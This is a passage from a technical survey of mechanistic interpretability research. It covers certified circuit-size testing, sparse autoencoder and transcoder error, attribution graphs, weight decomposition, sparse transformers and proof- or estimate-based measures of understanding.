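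A test that doesn't fix a level of abstraction would only measure whether two networks behave alike, which researchers can check without looking inside the networks.

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate activations to interpretations. The upper bound says that two interpretations differ by no more than the distance between the networks' representations, plus some error terms, plus a term for how much the implementations of each interpretation vary among themselves. A vague interpretation has very varied implementations, so similar activations then guarantee little. The lower bound is

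(representation distance − *e*) ÷ (*L* + 1),

where *L* measures how strongly the representations respond to changes in the circuit. The error *e* combines the difference between the networks' outputs with the error in converting between each network's layers and its output. However, a lemma in the same paper shows that under these assumptions the representation distance is never greater than *e*. The lower bound is therefore never above zero, and the case that different algorithms produce different activations rests mainly on the experiments.

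The result also depends on which inputs researchers use to record activations. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence by comparing weights directly, using a measure that ignores relabelling. However, the measure applies only to tensor-based models.

### The distance to the nearest counterexample

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. (They are a different team from the He and colleagues who studied modular addition.) A typical claim is that some set of at most two heads carries the answer to a task. A *certificate* is a rule for when to stop experimenting and accept the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of ever accepting it must be at most *α*, whatever the network's mechanism and however long the experiment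 runs.

An outcome is evidence for the claim if it is more probable under the real mechanism than under a rival mechanism that would make the claim false. The average strength of this evidence, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The rival that is hardest to rule out is the one whose outcomes look most like the real ones. The *information distance* to it is

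*D*\* = max over *w* of min over *θ*′ of Σ *w*ₐ KL(*P*ₐ(*θ*) ‖ *P*ₐ(*θ*′)).

Here *θ* is the real mechanism and *θ*′ is any mechanism under which the claim would be false. *P*ₐ is the distribution of outcomes in experiments of type *a*, and *w*ₐ is the share of experiments of that type. The minimum selects the *θ*′ that is closest to *θ*, and the maximum means that the researcher uses the mix of experiments that best separates the two.

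If *D*\* is zero, no number of experiments will establish the claim. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, that produce each output with the same probability for every input when read after two steps. Experiments that only set the input and read that output cannot tell them apart. If the experiments also record one internal unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1.

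If *D*\* is above zero, a certificate that always accepts the true claim in the end needs an average of at least

log(1/*α*) ÷ *D*\*

experiments, using the natural logarithm. He and colleagues prove that an adaptive procedure approaches this minimum as *α* becomes very small, even if the researcher knows nothing about the mechanism in advance.

### The cost of one claim

For circuits, the experiment is an interchange intervention, which replaces the activations of a set of parts with those from another input, called the donor. The intervention succeeds if the network then gives the right answer for the donor. Suppose the claim is that intervening on some set of at most three units succeeds more than 90% of the time, and the best such set has a success rate of 94%. The closest rival is a network in which that same set has a success rate of exactly 90%.

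A success favours the real mechanism by ln(0.94/0.90) = 0.0435. A failure counts against it by much more, ln(0.06/0.10) = −0.511, but failures are rare. The average is

*D*\* = 0.94 × 0.0435 − 0.06 × 0.511 ≈ 0.0102.

With *α* = 0.05, log(1/*α*) is 3.00, so the minimum is about 293 interventions. He and colleagues' practical certificate took more, because it also had to find the best set and estimate its success rate:

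| Best set's success rate (threshold 90%) | Minimum average | Practical certificate (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | about 1,260 | about 5,800 |
| 91% | about 5,200 | about 22,500 |

The amount of testing needed to confirm a claim about a network depends only on how close the network is to one for which the claim would be false. Halving the gap to that threshold roughly quadruples the testing needed.

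A common shortcut is to test every candidate set on the same batch of prompts and report the one that scores best. He et al. tried this on claims about language models that were false by half a percentage point. The shortcut accepted these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Their certificate accepted none of them in 3,600 trials.

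### Thirty networks with the same accuracy

He and colleagues applied this to 30 small recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) with different seeds. Each had six hidden units and learned to report parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. All 30 gave the right answer for all 64 six-digit strings.

To find the units that carry the running parity, the researchers had each network read two three-digit strings separately, then replaced some units' activations from the first string with those from the second. Suppose the first string is 100 (odd), the second is 110 (even), and the network reads 010 after the replacement. If the replaced units carry the parity, the network should answer "odd", because 110010 has three 1s. Otherwise it may answer "even", as it would for 100010. The researchers tested every set of units on all 512 combinations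 of strings, so the results don't depend on a search method.

They defined *circuit size* as the number of units in the smallest set with a success rate above a threshold. At a threshold of 90%, circuit size was two units in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in one. Reordering a network's units cannot change its circuit size, so these networks differ in more than the order of their units. They may still track parity by the same algorithm and differ only in how many units they spread it over.

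### Why circuit size jumps

Circuit size is a whole number determined by a threshold, so a tiny change in a success rate can alter it. With a threshold of 95%, the size is two if the best pair of heads succeeds 95.1% of the time. If that rate falls to 94.9%, the size becomes three or more, although the mechanism has barely changed.

This happened while one GPT-2 model was being trained. The best pair's success rates at the last five checkpoints were 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3%, so at a threshold of 95% the circuit size was 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2. The model's accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. A researcher who saw only the sizes might think the circuit had reorganised twice.

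The same effect complicates comparisons between seeds. He and colleagues measured circuit size for indirect object identification in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and in five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in seed. At the last word only, they replaced head outputs with those from a donor sentence that repeated the other name and so had the opposite answer. They tested all 144 heads individually and in pairs, and larger sets drawn from the 14 most influential heads.

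| Model | Best pair's success rate | Size at 90% | Size at 95% | Smallest set at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

At a threshold of 90%, all five seeds have a circuit size of two. At 95%, two of them need a third head, and at any threshold between 90.5% and 97.5%, some seeds need one and others don't. The success rates are more informative than the sizes here. They also explain why certifying a size of at most two at the 90% threshold took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81 but 72,728 for seed 343.

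GPT-2 small differs at either threshold, since its best pair succeeds less than half the time. OpenAI trained it separately, so something other than the seed could explain the difference. The smallest set for GPT-2 small contains three of the four S-inhibition heads in the published circuit.

The table also shows a similarity in depth, which circuit size doesn't measure. In every seed model, the only pair that passes at 90% consists of one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, though the head numbers are arbitrary. This is consistent with a shared arrangement in which a head in layer 8 passes a signal to a later one, but the swaps alone don't establish what each head does.

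These sets are much smaller than the 26-head circuit because the question is narrower. Replacing two heads at the last word is enough to change which name the model prefers, but those heads depend on earlier heads that identify which name occurred twice. He and colleagues' circuit size therefore does not measure how many heads a complete explanation would need.

### Audits of larger models

He and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, naming the capital of a country and answering multiple-choice questions. For each of 16 combinations of model and task, the researchers used a search to find candidate sets of heads and a pilot experiment to estimate their success rates. They recorded their claims and the expected number of interventions before starting the main tests.

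They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of these, the number of interventions was within the range they had predicted. The three failures were all at a threshold of 98% in the smallest model. The most-tested sets there succeeded between 98.0% and 98.1% of the time, and 200,000 interventions were not enough to determine whether they met the threshold.

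The high pass rate is a good result for the method, but it does not mean that 99% of claims about circuits are true, because the researchers chose claims that the pilot had suggested were true. Each certificate also has its own 5% risk of error, so a few of the 220 could have been wrong. He and colleagues tested the certified sets on new prompts, and every set exceeded its threshold.

All 223 claims had the form "at most *k* heads are enough", which a single successful set can prove. Showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every one. At the 90% threshold, this took between 672 and 2,560 interventions for all the single heads in a model, and between about 110,000 and 330,000 for all the pairs. In six of the 16 combinations, the two kinds of claim together gave the exact size of the smallest sufficient set. For example, recalling capitals takes exactly three heads in the Qwen2.5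 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, but exactly two in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. All three models have at least 99.9% accuracy.

The same method works for directions in activation space. In five models that refuse most harmful requests, He and colleagues certified that removing a single direction stops the model from refusing more than 90% of them. The certification took only 120 to 200 interventions per model.

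### A similarity score or a certified number

Certified circuit sizes can show that two networks differ but not that they are the same. If one network needs exactly two heads and another exactly three, we can conclude, with a known risk of error, that their mechanisms differ in at least that respect. If both need two, the heads might still do different things. Comparing more quantities would reveal more differences, but each needs its own definition, threshold and budget.

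A high congruity score is evidence that two networks share an algorithm, even if nobody knows what the algorithm is. But this evidence is weaker, because Sun and Toneva's confidence intervals reflect how much the score varies from sample to sample, not how often networks with different algorithms score high. Estimating that error rate would require many networks with known algorithms, and variants of them made in the same way as the language models' variants.

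The five GPT-2 seeds would be a useful test for Congruity. They share the same architecture and training data, so a low score between two of them could not be due to the differences between GPT-2 and Pythia. Two of the seeds need a third head at the 95% threshold, and researchers could also check whether these two score lower against the other three than those three score against one another.

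## How much of a language model current methods account for

The circuit for indirect object identification explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, a tiny part of what the model does. Nobody could find a circuit by hand for each of its other behaviors, so to cover a whole model, researchers break it up into one fixed list of parts that should be able to explain any output. They then measure how much of the model those parts reproduce.

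### Reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs activations exactly, and the size of the error is a first measure of what it misses. Researchers usually report the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² ÷ average of ‖*y* − *ȳ*‖²

Here *y* is the real activation, *ŷ* is the reconstruction and *ȳ* is the average activation. The FVU is 1 minus the explained variance, so a perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0.

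A small error can still ruin the output, because the FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, not by how much it affects the output. Suppose a layer has two dimensions. The first is 10 or −10, depending on the topic. The second is 0.5 if the next name should be Mary and −0.5 if it should be John. An SAE that reproduces the first number and always gives 0 for the second has an FVU of 0.25 ÷ 100.25, or about 0.25%, but a model that runs on this reconstruction no longer has the information that determines which name is correct.

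Real models are sensitive to such errors too. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, cite a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced the activations at one layer with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million latents. The model then predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training. For this reason, circuits built from SAE latents usually include the error as an extra part. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing these error terms from the residual stream severely disrupts the model, so the interpretable part of the circuit depends on error terms that people can't interpret.

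### Transcoders and replacement models

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but not the calculation that produced them. A *transcoder* approximates the calculation of an MLP block by predicting the block's output from its input, using a few active latents at a time. Researchers can replace the block with the transcoder and trace how one latent affects another.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose latents read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer *l* is

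*ŷ*ˡ = sum over all layers *k* ≤ *l* of *W*_dec^(*k*→*l*) *a*ᵏ,

where *a*ᵏ lists the activations of the latents that read from layer *k*. They trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 10 million | 30 million |
| Latents active per token | 88 | 235 |
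| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

Replacing every MLP block with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. The 18-layer model and its replacement had the same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The researchers chose prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest tokens.

A replacement whose output differs from the model's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the replacement for each prompt by adding back the exact error at every layer and token position and fixing the attention patterns at their original values. Its output then matches the original model's perfectly, but this isn't evidence for the explanation because the added errors guarantee the match.

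The result is an *attribution graph* for one next token. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active latents, the errors and the output, and its edges show how much each node contributes directly to another. For the prompt "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path in the graph computes that 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, and others estimate the size of the sum. The researchers tested this by reversing the latents for numbers ending in 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed.

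### Scoring an attribution graph

Error nodes have no inputs, so any influence that comes from one is unexplained. Two scores measure how much influence comes from elsewhere. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, set out the formulas. If *A*(*v*, *u*) is the direct effect of node *u* on node *v*, first convert the effects on each node into shares:

*Â*(*v*, *u*) = |*A*(*v*, *u*)| ÷ (sum of |*A*(*v*, *w*)| over all nodes *w*).

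Then add up the paths of every length:

*B* = *Â* + *Â*² + *Â*³ + …

*B*(*t*, *u*) is the total influence of node *u* on the output *t*. The *replacement score* is the share of this influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt:

replacement = sum of *B*(*t*, *e*) over the prompt's tokens *e*.

The *completeness score* looks at one step at a time. If *f*(*v*) is the share of node *v*'s direct input that does not come from errors,

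completeness = [sum of *B*(*t*, *v*) × *f*(*v*)] ÷ [sum of *B*(*t*, *v*)],

where the sums cover the latents and the output itself, which has a weight of 1. Despite its name, this score is unrelated to circuit completeness, which compares a circuit and a network after the same removals.

Suppose a graph is a single chain of four links from the prompt to the output, and each node gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from an error. The completeness score is 0.9. The replacement score is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, because each link passes on only 90% of the influence.

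Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for an example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", first using the cross-layer transcoder and then using separate transcoders for each layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports approximate scores for two small public models. Zhuo and colleagues average scores across 100 prompts in a model with 8 billion parameters.

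| Model | Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, one prompt | One per layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 18-layer model, same prompt | Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | Cross-layer | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Qwen3 8B, 100 prompts | Cross-layer | 0.617 | 0.902 |

In Qwen3 8B, about 38% of the influence on the output started in error nodes. The rows come from different prompts and transcoders, so they don't show how the scores change with model size.

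Using more latents raises the replacement score, so a higher score does not always mean a better explanation. One of the transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues compared had the worst reconstruction (an FVU of 32%) but the second-best replacement score, apparently because it used 452 latents per token while the others used at most 360. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that using all of a model's own neurons gives a replacement score of 1 but explains nothing. In its comparison at 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than the model's neurons but another did not, whereas Ameisen and colleagues had found a clear advantage for transcoders.

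The graphs people read also cover less than one would expect from the scores. A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers keep only the most influential nodes and count the rest as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. With the default setting, the graph had 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

Better training methods have improved coverage slowly. Zhuo and colleagues let the transcoder divide its active latents unevenly among layers, which lowered the average FVU from 27.6% to 27.1%. With equal numbers of latents per layer, the FVU was between 5% and 12% in the first few layers and above 40% in the middle layers, 15 to 19. The new method lowered the FVU there by less than two points. Doubling the number of latents lowered the FVU by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the FVU would take about 76 times as many latents.

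### What circuit tracing leaves out

The largest gap is attention. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Induction heads complete text like this by matching the two uses of "Aunt", but the graph showed only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" had appeared before. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because option B was marked as correct, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. The replacement and completeness scores can be high in such cases because they treat the attention patterns as fixed.

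Kamath and others later extended the graphs to attention layers. Bushnaq and colleagues object that this extension still does not divide attention into functional units that can span several heads.

Ameisen and colleagues also couldn't trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, because nearly all the nodes at those tokens were errors. Their graphs also show only active latents, although a model sometimes gives an answer because something has switched a latent off. For instance, recognising a famous name suppresses Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" latents.

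The transcoder may also reach the right activations through different steps than the model does. In one graph made with per-layer transcoders, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other through many layers. A cross-layer transcoder can skip these steps, because a single early latent contributes to every later layer. To check for such differences, the researchers disturbed the activations in both the 18-layer model and its replacement. One layer later, the two had changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they agreed much less over further layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about neighbouring steps than about long chains of steps. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" how a model reached an output.

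Each graph also covers only one token of one response. To describe the model on all inputs, researchers would have to read the connections between latents directly from the transcoder's weights. Ameisen and colleagues did this for two-digit addition, where they could limit the analysis to the relevant latents. Outside addition, the connections were mostly hard to interpret, partly because many strong ones join latents that never fire together.

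### Splitting up the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *Δ*.

Each component measures its input along one direction, *v*, and adds a proportional amount along another, *u*. *Δ* is the part of the weights that the components don't capture, and training keeps it small. Because the components and *Δ* add up to the original weights, each component is part of the model rather than an imitation of it. The same procedure works for attention layers and MLP blocks.

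Training also favors sets of components in which only a few are needed for any one input. A second network estimates the importance *g* of each component at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each component by a number between *g* and 1 and checks that the model's output stays the same. A component with importance 1 has to stay intact, while one with importance 0 can be kept, weakened or removed.

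The output should stay the same under *every* such combination, which is a much stricter test than removing all the unneeded components at once. Suppose a model has a single weight of 2, decomposed into 2, 3 and −3. Removing the 3 and the −3 together leaves 2, so they look unneeded, but removing only the −3 leaves 5. Under VPD's test, the 3 and the −3 therefore don't count as unneeded, and adding them doesn't improve the decomposition.

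The weaker test would accept even a lookup table. For every training input, someone could invent a component that gives the right output on that input, then add one last component so that they all sum to the original weights. Keeping only the component for the current input would reproduce the model's output perfectly, but the components would not explain how the model works. They fail the stricter test because leaving some of the other components on ruins the output.

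The stricter test matters for coverage because it lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and a second set explains the output on another input, a model with both sets switched on should still give the right output on each. In principle, researchers could keep merging explanations until they covered the whole model. But the test never removes a component it counts as needed, so it can miss a backup that would take over if that component failed.

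VPD cannot try every combination, so it samples some at random and searches for others with an adversary. The adversary repeatedly adjusts the multipliers to change the model's output as much as possible.

### How well the components reproduce a model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. They left out the tables that convert tokens to activations and back, so the decomposition covers about 28 million of the parameters. They found roughly 10,000 components in use across the model, with an average of 205 needed at each token.

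The table shows the model's loss when it runs on the components without *Δ*. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Components running | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

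The last row is the most relevant to explanation because it covers the components a researcher would look at. They reproduce much of the model's behaviour but lose most of what it learned in the later part of training. The result still compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, where the SAE replaced only one layer, although the two models are so different that the comparison is rough.

The adversary does far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far it moved the model's predictions, using the KL divergence, which is 0 if the predictions don't change. It was 0.83 after 20 rounds of adjustment, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, by which point the output was nothing like the original model's. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded components therefore matter a great deal. The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, because an adversary can add up faint effects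 from many components with almost no role in the computation. But they expect much more robustness is possible, and they don't know how much is needed for explanations to combine reliably.

An explanation can omit many components and still pass the weaker test. For example, the model predicts a closing ">" after "< u , v". A graph of 14 components was enough for this prediction when all other components were removed together, but it failed completely against the adversary. For the similar prompt "< u", a graph built to withstand the adversary had 162 components.

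When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks at once, VPD also increased the loss less than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. This comparison favoured VPD because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train to match each layer. When the transcoders trained on the final output too, the best of them did better than VPD, but only with the kind of input they had received during training. Some had received the original model's activations, and others had received activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. With the other kind of input, their loss rose by 1.6 to 3.5, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for VPD with either kind. The transcoders had apparently learned to correct for one another's errors, which the original MLP blocks don't do.

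VPD explains part of the attention computation that circuit tracing leaves unexplained. Head 1 in layer 1 is the model's clearest previous-token head, but the two components most involved in attending to the previous token also act through other heads in that layer, so an explanation based only on head 1 would leave out part of the mechanism.

A list of components is only a starting point for explaining a model. Bushnaq and colleagues traced a handful of behaviours, and they acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly one component influences another but not what function connects them. Without those functions, nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone.

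### Decomposing the same model again

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with five seeds while keeping the language model fixed, so any disagreement comes from the method. For each part found with one seed, they took the cosine similarity of its closest match with another seed, then averaged:

| Method | Trained to match | Average best match |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, output directions (*u*) | Final output | 0.48 |
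| VPD, input directions (*v*) | Final output | 0.52 |
| Per-layer transcoder | Final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoder | Each layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Each layer | 0.61 |

Untrained VPD components scored about 0.13, so VPD finds some of the same structure each time. But transcoders trained in the usual way were clearly more consistent. Whole VPD components, which match only if both of their directions match, scored 0.28.

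The researchers reply that consistency is desirable, but that faithfulness to the model's mechanism is probably closer to what a method should achieve. They suspect that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct set of parts. This is plausible, given how many valid explanations Méloux and colleagues found for a network with six hidden neurons. A method can also give the same wrong answer every time. But the reply would be stronger if the five decompositions were known to be faithful. The main one breaks down under adversarial testing, so some of the disagreement may come from imperfect decompositions.

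The VPD paper argues that VPD doesn't split one mechanism into many narrow ones. Part of its evidence is that only 2.7% of the components in a small VPD decomposition had more than one match (a cosine above 0.5) in a larger one, compared with 57% for per-layer transcoders. But VPD components seldom have even one close match in another run, so this figure would be low whether or not they were splitting. Better evidence is that the number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when VPD was given up to eight times as many to work with, whereas transcoders kept adding latents.

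### Models trained to be easier to explain

Some researchers change how a model is trained so that its own units are easier to interpret. In November 2025, Gao and others at OpenAI described transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. This makes the circuits small enough to inspect.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead limited the number of active neurons. Their main model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the highest activations can fire on any given token. They tested automatic descriptions of the neurons in much the same way as descriptions of SAE latents are tested. Predictions of whether a neuron would fire, based on these descriptions, were correct 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with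 the same loss and 50% for guessing.

Circuits in this model are very small. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of that probability when the researchers set all the others to zero. Some of the eleven respond to words such as "for" and "something", one responds to hunger, and others promote verbs. Reversing and amplifying the hunger neuron made "eat" much less likely. In 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer met the same 95% standard, with a median of 12.

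These are among the most readable circuits in any model trained on natural language, but each explains only one word after one prompt. They contain only MLP neurons, so like attribution graphs they don't explain attention. They are also incomplete even for that one word, since the model still gave "eat" about 20% of its original probability with the eleven neurons removed.

Because the model's real units are known, researchers can also use it to check other methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of its MLP blocks, with the correct number of latents and the correct number active at a time. The transcoder's latents were closer to the real neurons, with an average best cosine of 0.71 for their output directions, compared with 0.47 for the SAE. But the transcoder's reconstruction error was only 1%, so a method can reproduce a layer almost perfectly with latents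 that differ noticeably from its real neurons.

It is less clear what we can learn about an ordinary model from a sparse one. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary, dense MLP block to imitate the sparse one, and found that each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. The sparse neurons help explain this dense block because it learned to copy them. A model trained separately on the same text has no such connection to the sparse one. Even networks of identical design can learn different mechanisms when only the random seed changes, and a sparse model also differs from an ordinary one in design. Researchers would have to test each sparse circuit on the ordinary model before using it to explain that model.

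Developers could avoid the problem by using sparse models in place of ordinary ones, if these performed well enough. Across 35 models of different widths and sparsity, Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss was roughly proportional to

*M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015),

where *M* is the width of the MLP blocks and *K* the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires blocks about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. That is a modest price, but the formula comes from five-layer models of children's stories, and may not hold for larger models or harder text. All 35 models also share one seed, so they can't show whether a retrained sparse model would have the same neurons.

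## Measuring full understanding with proofs and estimates

A model's own neurons can get a perfect coverage score without explaining anything, so a high score doesn't show that a network is understood. Two lines of research have looked for a stricter measure. One penalizes explanations for their length, and the other for the number of coincidences they rely on. Both have worked only on very small networks.

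### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP blocks, and has to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 of these transformers from different seeds, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

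They first worked out how one of these networks does the task. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 50 gets roughly 40 times as much as 47. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but this rarely matters, because it affects the answer only when all four numbers are that small. Measurements on the other networks supported the same explanation.

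Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is the calculation itself, which uses one network's weights to produce a lower bound on its accuracy. A new seed changes the weights but not the argument, so Gross and colleagues could use the same explanation for all 151 networks and calculate a separate bound for each.

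A good proof is short and gives a tight bound. Its length is the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The bound "the accuracy is at least 0%" needs no calculation but is useless. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, but takes a very large number of operations. An explanation helps if it gives a tight bound with far fewer operations.

| Proof | Operations | Average bound | Unexplained dimensions |
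|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The brute-force proof checks all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million, and uses no explanation at all.

The cubic proof uses the network's structure by analyzing separately where the head looks, what it copies, and what passes directly from the last number to the output. The researchers showed that it is then enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For the input (10, 20, 50, 30), these include (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30). If the network is right on all such simplified versions, it must be right on the original. The proof is called cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the range of numbers.

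Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They rely on the finding that the attention a number gets depends on its own size and hardly at all on the last number in the list. If the largest number is 50, for example, a proof might group all numbers up to 45 and use the worst case in the group for each of them. The refinement in the table first separates out the part of a quantity that stays nearly constant, so the proof uses the worst case only for the small part that varies. This doubled the bound without making the proof noticeably longer.

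*Unexplained dimensionality* is the number of values still needed to determine the network's behaviour if the explanation's assumptions are right. A brute-force proof uses no such assumptions, so it needs 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2^30 values. The cubic proof needs about 3 × 64² values. Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, which Gross and colleagues take as evidence that short proofs require understanding. However, the measure does not reflect how well the assumptions fit the network. The sub-cubic proof leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the cubic one but gives a much worse bound because its simplifications fit less well.

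Some of the short proofs also show how well the same explanation fits the network trained from each seed. These proofs treat the head's attention as a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, and put a worst-case limit on the effect of anything the pattern leaves out. The resulting bound tended to be tighter for networks in which this pattern was more dominant. Even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, however, the pattern's dominance accounted for only 41% of the variation in the bound.

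### Why small errors accumulate

A proof must allow for the worst case in every part of the network it leaves unexplained. Suppose the network's right answer leads by 1 point, and ten unexplained parts each raise or lower that lead by 0.2. If all ten lower it, the lead becomes −1 and the network is wrong. Unless the proof rules out this case, it cannot guarantee that the network is right, even if the ten effects nearly always cancel.

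Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to shorten their proofs further. The table of attention from each number to every other number is a product of several matrices, and one pattern describes the finished table very well. To avoid multiplying the matrices, they simplified each one separately and added up the possible errors. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the bound on accuracy became trivial. Multiplying the matrices would solve the problem, but the proof was meant to avoid that work. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up.

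Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later applied compact proofs to networks that combine group operations. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, and the organisation that funded their project has since pursued this idea.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on mathematical methods for checking that AI systems are safe. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, because it is too hard to prove that a network has no hidden structure that would make errors line up. ARC proposes assuming that there is no such structure until someone finds some, and then revising the estimate. For instance, treating the digits of π as random suggests that a tenth of them are zeros, which is a sensible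 estimate even without a proof.

In the example with ten errors, the network is wrong only if at least eight of them lower the lead. If each is equally likely to raise or lower it, this happens in 56 of 1,024 cases, so the estimated accuracy is 94.5%, while a proof could guarantee nothing. ARC also produced such an estimate for the transformer that finds the largest of several numbers, and it came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs had. But unlike a proven bound, an estimate can be too high.

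ARC now calls these *mechanistic estimates*, meaning that they are deduced from the network's structure instead of inferred from a sample of its outputs. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, an explanation of a trained model is a mechanistic estimate of its loss or accuracy. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network whose structure seems to imply an average output of 0, but which outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimate changes only for the hundred tested inputs, and stays near 0 overall until someone finds a reason why the network outputs 1.

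### Counting surprise

A crude guess can also be a mechanistic estimate, so ARC needs a way to tell when an explanation is good enough. Its strictest measure is *surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The unit is the bit. A yes-or-no check that passes counts as 1 bit if both outcomes were equally likely, and a 1-in-2,048 event counts as 11 bits, because 2^11 = 2,048.

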